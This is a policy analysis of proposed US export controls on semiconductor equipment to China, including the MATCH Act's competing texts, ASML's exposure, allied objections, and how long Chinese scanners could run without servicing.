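The American Enterprise Institute wants the Commerce Department to control scanners by measurable features: wavelength, lens aperture, overlay and use of immersion. Officials would not have to judge each buyer's plans or prove that a seller knew about them. US rules already control the most advanced scanners this way. The institute would extend the method to older models and presume denial of export licenses for every buyer in China.

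According to the institute, the limits would stop only scanners that could make advanced chips after refurbishment. Those scanners are hard to single out because ASML's immersion models differ mainly in overlay, which fabs can improve after purchase. An overlay limit of 2.4 nm would let through the older NXT:1965Ci. A limit that accounted for upgrades would have to cover every immersion scanner, including those that 28 nm fabs use for ordinary production.

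A fab that lost access to immersion scanners could still make 28 nm chips. The closest wires on these chips have a pitch of 90 nm, so the fab could split them between two masks, each with a pitch of 180 nm, which a dry scanner prints easily. The extra masks and exposures would raise the cost.

Dry scanners could produce some of the patterns for a 7 nm chip. Quadruple patterning of the fins starts from lines 120 nm apart, and the closest wires could start from lines 160 nm apart. Cuts and vias would be much harder. Openings on one mask would have to be about 116 nm apart instead of 80 nm, so a row of vias on wires 40 nm apart would need three masks instead of two. ASML's dry NXT:1470 also keeps overlay error on product wafers only to within 4.5 nm, whereas ASML's target for the 7 nm node is 3.5 nm. A ban on immersion scanners would therefore make 7 nm production slower and less reliable, but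 would not physically prevent it.

The institute's proposal covers only lithography, so Chinese fabs could still buy the etchers and deposition tools that carry out much of the multipatterning process. Regulators could set similar limits for those machines, as category 3B993 already does for gas-valve speeds and temperature zones, but a fab can often replace the parts that these limits cover.

A buyer could also import restricted parts separately and assemble them in China. The institute acknowledges this risk and suggests controlling vital components too, but it would start with whole machines because building a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one. That order makes sense for new scanners, but parts matter more for the machines China already has, since Chinese fabs have reportedly been upgrading them with second-hand parts.

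### Tools that China cannot make

A chokepoint tool is one that the restricted country cannot yet make at comparable quality and volume. The case for banning only these tools is that banning others mostly shifts sales to Chinese suppliers. A tool can be a chokepoint whether or not mature fabs use it. Immersion scanners, for example, are chokepoint tools but are also standard in 28 nm fabs.

For tools other than scanners, the reach of such a ban depends on how narrowly officials define each type of tool. AMEC, for example, can supply etchers for some steps at 5 nm but not for every step at 28 nm. If officials treated all etchers as one type, China would fail the test and the ban would cover even etchers for coarse wiring. If they assessed each step separately, foreign companies could keep selling the simpler etchers, and a fab could use them for the upper layers of a 7 nm chip.

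### Everything for 300 mm wafers

In 2025, the House Select Committee and McGuire proposed a broader ban on all tools for 300 mm wafers. The ban would be easy to apply because a machine's robot arms and wafer holders show which wafer size it takes. Some machines can switch sizes with a change of parts, so the ban would have to include those parts.

This would cover the furnaces, cleaners and polishers that the other tool-based controls miss. It would also restrict much production that is far less advanced than 7 nm. For example, Hua Hong's Fab 7, which makes nothing finer than 55 nm, would be unable to buy a foreign polisher. Chinese companies could still equip 200 mm fabs, but each wafer would yield less than half as many chips as a 300 mm wafer.

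A wider ban adds less to a chokepoint ban than the difference in scope suggests. If Chinese toolmakers can supply a good substitute for a tool, banning it mainly shifts the order to them, and a well-made chokepoint list would already include the tools they can't replace. The wider ban would help most if officials drew up that list badly, or if Chinese suppliers had good machines but needed years to make enough of them.

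### Every fab of a named company

The fourth proposal treats all of a company's fabs as advanced once the company is on a list. SMIC could no longer order an etcher for an old fab and move it to a newer one, because both would face the same restrictions. Putting the advanced line in a separate building would not avoid the restrictions either.

Most of the direct burden falls on mature production. SMIC's fabs for power-management chips would need a licence for a spare valve, even if they use 200 mm wafers and could never make a processor. Companies not on the list could still misstate their node, so it matters whether "affiliate" covers sister companies as well as subsidiaries.

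### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) combines a chokepoint ban with company designations. Members of Congress introduced it in April 2026, and the two chambers' texts differ considerably. The Senate version is the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The House version used here is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewrite prepared for a committee vote that month. Congressional leaders have since negotiated a third version for the annual defence bill. Details of that version come from Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and a dash marks details it does not give.

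| | Senate bill | House text | Defence bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | – |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with an unclear standard | Licence instead of an outright ban |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | – |
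| Cryogenic etchers banned China-wide by name | Yes | No | – |
| Expiry | None | Five years | – |

#### Which tools count

Both texts define a chokepoint tool as a machine or component that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea do not make in enough volume and with capabilities comparable to those of the world's leading product.

The U.S. Senate bill makes this test very hard for Chinese toolmakers to pass. They would have to supply 75% of current demand from these countries. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would also have to be willing to choose the Chinese tool over the market leader's for mass production, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. An etcher that works well in a Chinese 28 nm fab would fail the test if TSMC still preferred an American one. The House text omits these definitions and leaves it to officials to decide how to make the comparison.

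Both texts also list tools that count from the start. The Senate list includes all immersion DUV scanners and everything in category 3B993, although officials could remove a 3B993 item that fails the general test. The House text takes only the scanner entry, 3B993.f.1, from that category and applies it "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2".

That exclusion probably widens the ban. The excluded parameter appears to be the overlay band, from above 1.50 nm to 2.40 nm. Without it, the entry would cover any scanner with a calculated resolution of 45 nm or less, which includes every ASML immersion model. The 1965Ci, which now falls outside the band by 0.1 nm, would be covered, and ASML could not avoid the ban by selling a scanner with a looser overlay specification. The exclusion could also be read as exempting scanners inside the band, including the 1980Di, but the drafters are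 unlikely to have meant that, because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

The House text drops the automatic China-wide ban on cryogenic etchers, which cut the deep holes in flash memory. It also leaves out the Senate bill's bans on tools for depositing cobalt and tools for making the vertical connections through stacked dies, as in high-bandwidth memory. Officials could still add any of these tools if China could not make them. YMTC, China's main flash memory maker, would face restrictions on them anyway as a named company. The change therefore matters mostly for memory fabs that are neither named nor identified by officials as advanced. It has little effect on 7 nm logic.

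Apart from scanners, the House list adds little to existing American countrywide controls. Most of the new China-wide restrictions would therefore fall on ASML and, to a lesser extent, Nikon, unless officials used the general test to add more American tools.

#### Which fabs count

In the House text, "key facilities" include all Chinese toolmakers and the Chinese fabs that make advanced-node chips. They also include the fabs of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, if US end-use or end-user rules already restricted the company at the start of 2026. The restrictions on these facilities cover any item under US jurisdiction.

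The Senate bill adds Hua Hong and Huawei, and extends to any facility under common ownership or control with a named company. It would therefore cover Hua Hong Group's Fab 6, which belongs to a sister company of Hua Hong Semiconductor. The House text would cover Fab 6 only if officials concluded that it produces advanced chips.

Another Senate clause covers any company that has a joint venture, a research agreement or a similar arrangement with a named chipmaker or with any Chinese toolmaker. Under a literal reading, a single agreement with AMEC to develop an etcher would make an independent 55 nm fab a covered facility. Chinese toolmakers need fabs to test their machines, so the clause could reach a large part of the industry. It would close the gap for new affiliates, but it would hurt mature production nearly as much as a 300 mm ban.

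Both texts exempt a fab from the China-wide ban if it already exists when the law passes and stays under foreign ownership. TSMC could keep buying immersion scanners for its Nanjing fab, subject to today's rules, but it could not equip a new site in China. Neither text specifies whether a new building at an existing site would qualify.

#### How it would bind allies

The bill gives the Netherlands and Japan time to adopt equivalent controls. If they do not, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on their tools, either directly or by restricting essential components. The American Enterprise Institute points out that ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a company in California, which gives Washington a legal basis for controlling machines assembled in the Netherlands.

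News reports give different deadlines because the House and Senate texts differ. The House deadline is 240 days and could be extended to 300, while the Senate deadline reaches 240 days only with its full extension. A longer deadline gives diplomats more time, but it also gives Chinese fabs more time to stockpile. The American Enterprise Institute says they did so during the two years it took the Netherlands to expand its controls.

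The Senate text also seems to contain a drafting error. The request to allies in one clause is for controls on chokepoint tools, but under another clause, officials can certify that an ally has complied only if it has countrywide controls on all chipmaking equipment. An ally that controlled only chokepoint tools could not be certified.

#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Its best route into law is now the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico, which described this as his first sign of support.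 He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

As of 5 December, the MATCH Act was not law. Negotiators wanted to finish the defence package before 20 December and expected to release its text within days.

### The cost to mature chips, toolmakers and allies

China makes a large share of the world's mature chips, so restrictions on its fabs could affect carmakers and appliance makers everywhere. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) says the bill's ban covers immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers for both advanced and mature chips. Chuck Schumer, a co-sponsor, presents the bill as a way to stop China from dominating the whole chip industry.

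A ban on new tools would slow the growth of Chinese mature production but leave existing lines running. Refusing to service installed machines would endanger supply more. Some observers cited by Faisal expect Washington to keep granting service licences because a big drop in Chinese output could raise prices worldwide.

Estimates of ASML's loss vary. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the company expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. With quarterly sales at the third-quarter level of €11.7 billion, that share would be worth roughly €9 billion a year. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, which would be most of that business. A Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue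 by 10%. If China's share stayed at 20%, ASML would keep about half of its Chinese sales.

The lower figure fits the House text better, because dry scanners would remain legal for many mature fabs and foreign-owned fabs could still buy immersion models. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That could happen under the Senate's clause on partners, but not under the House text.

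American toolmakers object instead to facing stricter rules than their foreign competitors. Senator Pete Ricketts says the present system "puts American companies last". The House Select Committee's data supports him, since American sales to restricted buyers fell while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron rose. Matching controls on foreign toolmakers would end that disadvantage, but mainly by reducing foreign sales, and American companies would not regain the sales they lost.

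The Dutch government objects most to the United States setting export rules for other countries. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry says each country should set its own rules and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise says that allies have to negotiate export controls with each other. Sjoerdsma has been working with Germany, France and the European Commission to block the bill, and says the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it passes.

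Dutch politicians have also appealed directly to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes a warning that the bill could weaken the technological lead it is meant to protect. Two days later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). He also planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Jetten argues that both the United States and China depend on Europe for lithography, so America would lose too if ASML lost its market.

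Supporters reply that the bill puts diplomacy first. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it prudent to work with allies before imposing extraterritorial controls. The Senate text would also have officials consider positive incentives for allies. But a negotiation with a fixed deadline and a penalty for refusal is closer to an ultimatum than Feldgoise's description implies. The 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan shows that persuasion can work, though Chinese fabs kept buying scanners while the allies worked out their rules.

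### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. A Chinese fab that can buy an ASML scanner has little commercial reason to struggle with an unproven domestic one. If it can't buy one, it commits to a domestic supplier, and its engineers help that supplier fix the machine.

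SMIC has been testing China's first domestic immersion scanner, designed for 28 nm. The American Enterprise Institute says SMIC is using it with multipatterning for 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips, and cites this as an example of the danger in exporting mature-node tools. But no export control applies to a machine that China built itself. The example instead shows that Chinese toolmakers are already working on a substitute while ASML can still sell some immersion scanners in China.

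Testing a scanner is far from replacing ASML. China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, so meeting 75% of that demand would take about 68 machines a year. These machines would also have to match ASML's speed and overlay consistently before an advanced chipmaker would choose them. Even then, immersion scanners would stay on both lists of banned tools, because officials can't remove them under either text.

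Chinese companies are closer to replacing foreign suppliers in etching and deposition. AMEC and NAURA already sell to mature fabs. Chinese toolmakers had large gaps at 7 nm in 2023 and have improved since. The simple tools used for coarse layers are still much easier to replace than the tools used for fins.

Dassen's argument is therefore more persuasive against a 300 mm ban than against a scanner ban. A 300 mm ban would give Chinese makers of etchers, cleaners and furnaces a protected home market just as their products become good enough to use. A scanner ban would give Chinese scanner makers the same protection, but they have much further to go, and the ban would limit chip production in the meantime.

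The MATCH Act also tries to slow Chinese toolmakers. Both texts treat them like advanced fabs, which would cut them off from foreign parts. The House text asks officials to consider specific components, including the chucks that hold wafers, radio-frequency generators for plasma, optics and lasers. This is a serious answer to Dassen if Chinese toolmakers still depend on such parts. It weakens as Chinese suppliers learn to make the parts, and small components are easier to smuggle than scanners.

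### How long would scanners run without ASML?

A ban on sales does not affect the immersion scanners already in China. Faisal cites a consultancy's estimate that there are 343. Supporters of the MATCH Act therefore want to restrict servicing too. Both texts define servicing broadly to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice on adjusting a process.

The texts differ in how strictly they control servicing. The Senate bill requires a licence to service chokepoint tools anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned fabs, and officials would have a policy of refusing it. The House text also requires a licence but sets no clear standard for granting one. It presumes denial for sales and mentions servicing separately, but later requires officials to certify that they review both under "the same standard". In the defence-bill version, ASML would need US permission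 to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban.

The American Enterprise Institute says scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often performs on site. Faisal writes that fabs could stop operating without it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, doubts that the scanners would stop so soon.

Independent engineers already install and calibrate parts in Chinese scanners, and a fab can take apart one machine to keep others running. China also has far more scanners than its advanced lines need. The reported goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month would take about 57 scanners on a cautious estimate. The time it would take for the fleet to shrink from 343 to 57 depends on how many machines fail each year:

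| Share of remaining scanners lost each year | Time until 57 remain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years |
| 30% | 5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |

These loss rates are illustrative, since nobody has run a fleet of this size without ASML's support. They are also based on the assumption that China would move its surviving scanners to advanced production, in which case mature and memory fabs would lose theirs first. A service ban could therefore cause a shortage of ordinary chips well before it stopped the 7 nm lines.

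Lost accuracy would hurt advanced chips more than mature ones. A neglected scanner may drift out of alignment long before it breaks down. An overlay error of 3 nm would be tolerable for many layers at 28 nm, where one immersion exposure can print the wires, but it would badly impair multipatterning at 7 nm. A ban might therefore first lower yields on advanced chips while the machines kept running. Whether yields fell before the machines broke down would depend on how well Chinese engineers could calibrate the scanners, and outsiders know little about that.

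A lithographer writing under a pseudonym argued in November 2026 that Chinese toolmakers would learn from ASML's scanners if the company stopped supporting them. A fab that still depends on ASML's support has a reason not to dismantle its machines or share what it learns. Without that support, its engineers would have to work out how each part behaves and find someone in China to make replacements. Those suppliers would have a ready market, because hundreds of scanners would need the same parts.

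Repairing a scanner is still much easier than building one. Taking a scanner apart can teach an engineer how its wafer stage works, but not how to polish a lens to the required accuracy. Engineers outside ASML also already do such work, so they would learn less from it than the argument implies. A complete ban would probably speed up the supply of spare parts first, and new scanners only later.

Servicing also lets ASML's engineers see which layers a scanner prints and how tightly they have to align, which is good evidence of the node. A ban would end those visits, but the licence in the defence-bill version could preserve them if officials approved routine repairs at mature fabs and required ASML to report signs of advanced production. ASML's Chinese customers might then turn to independent engineers sooner, and the Dutch government would have to accept its leading company reporting on customers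 to Washington.
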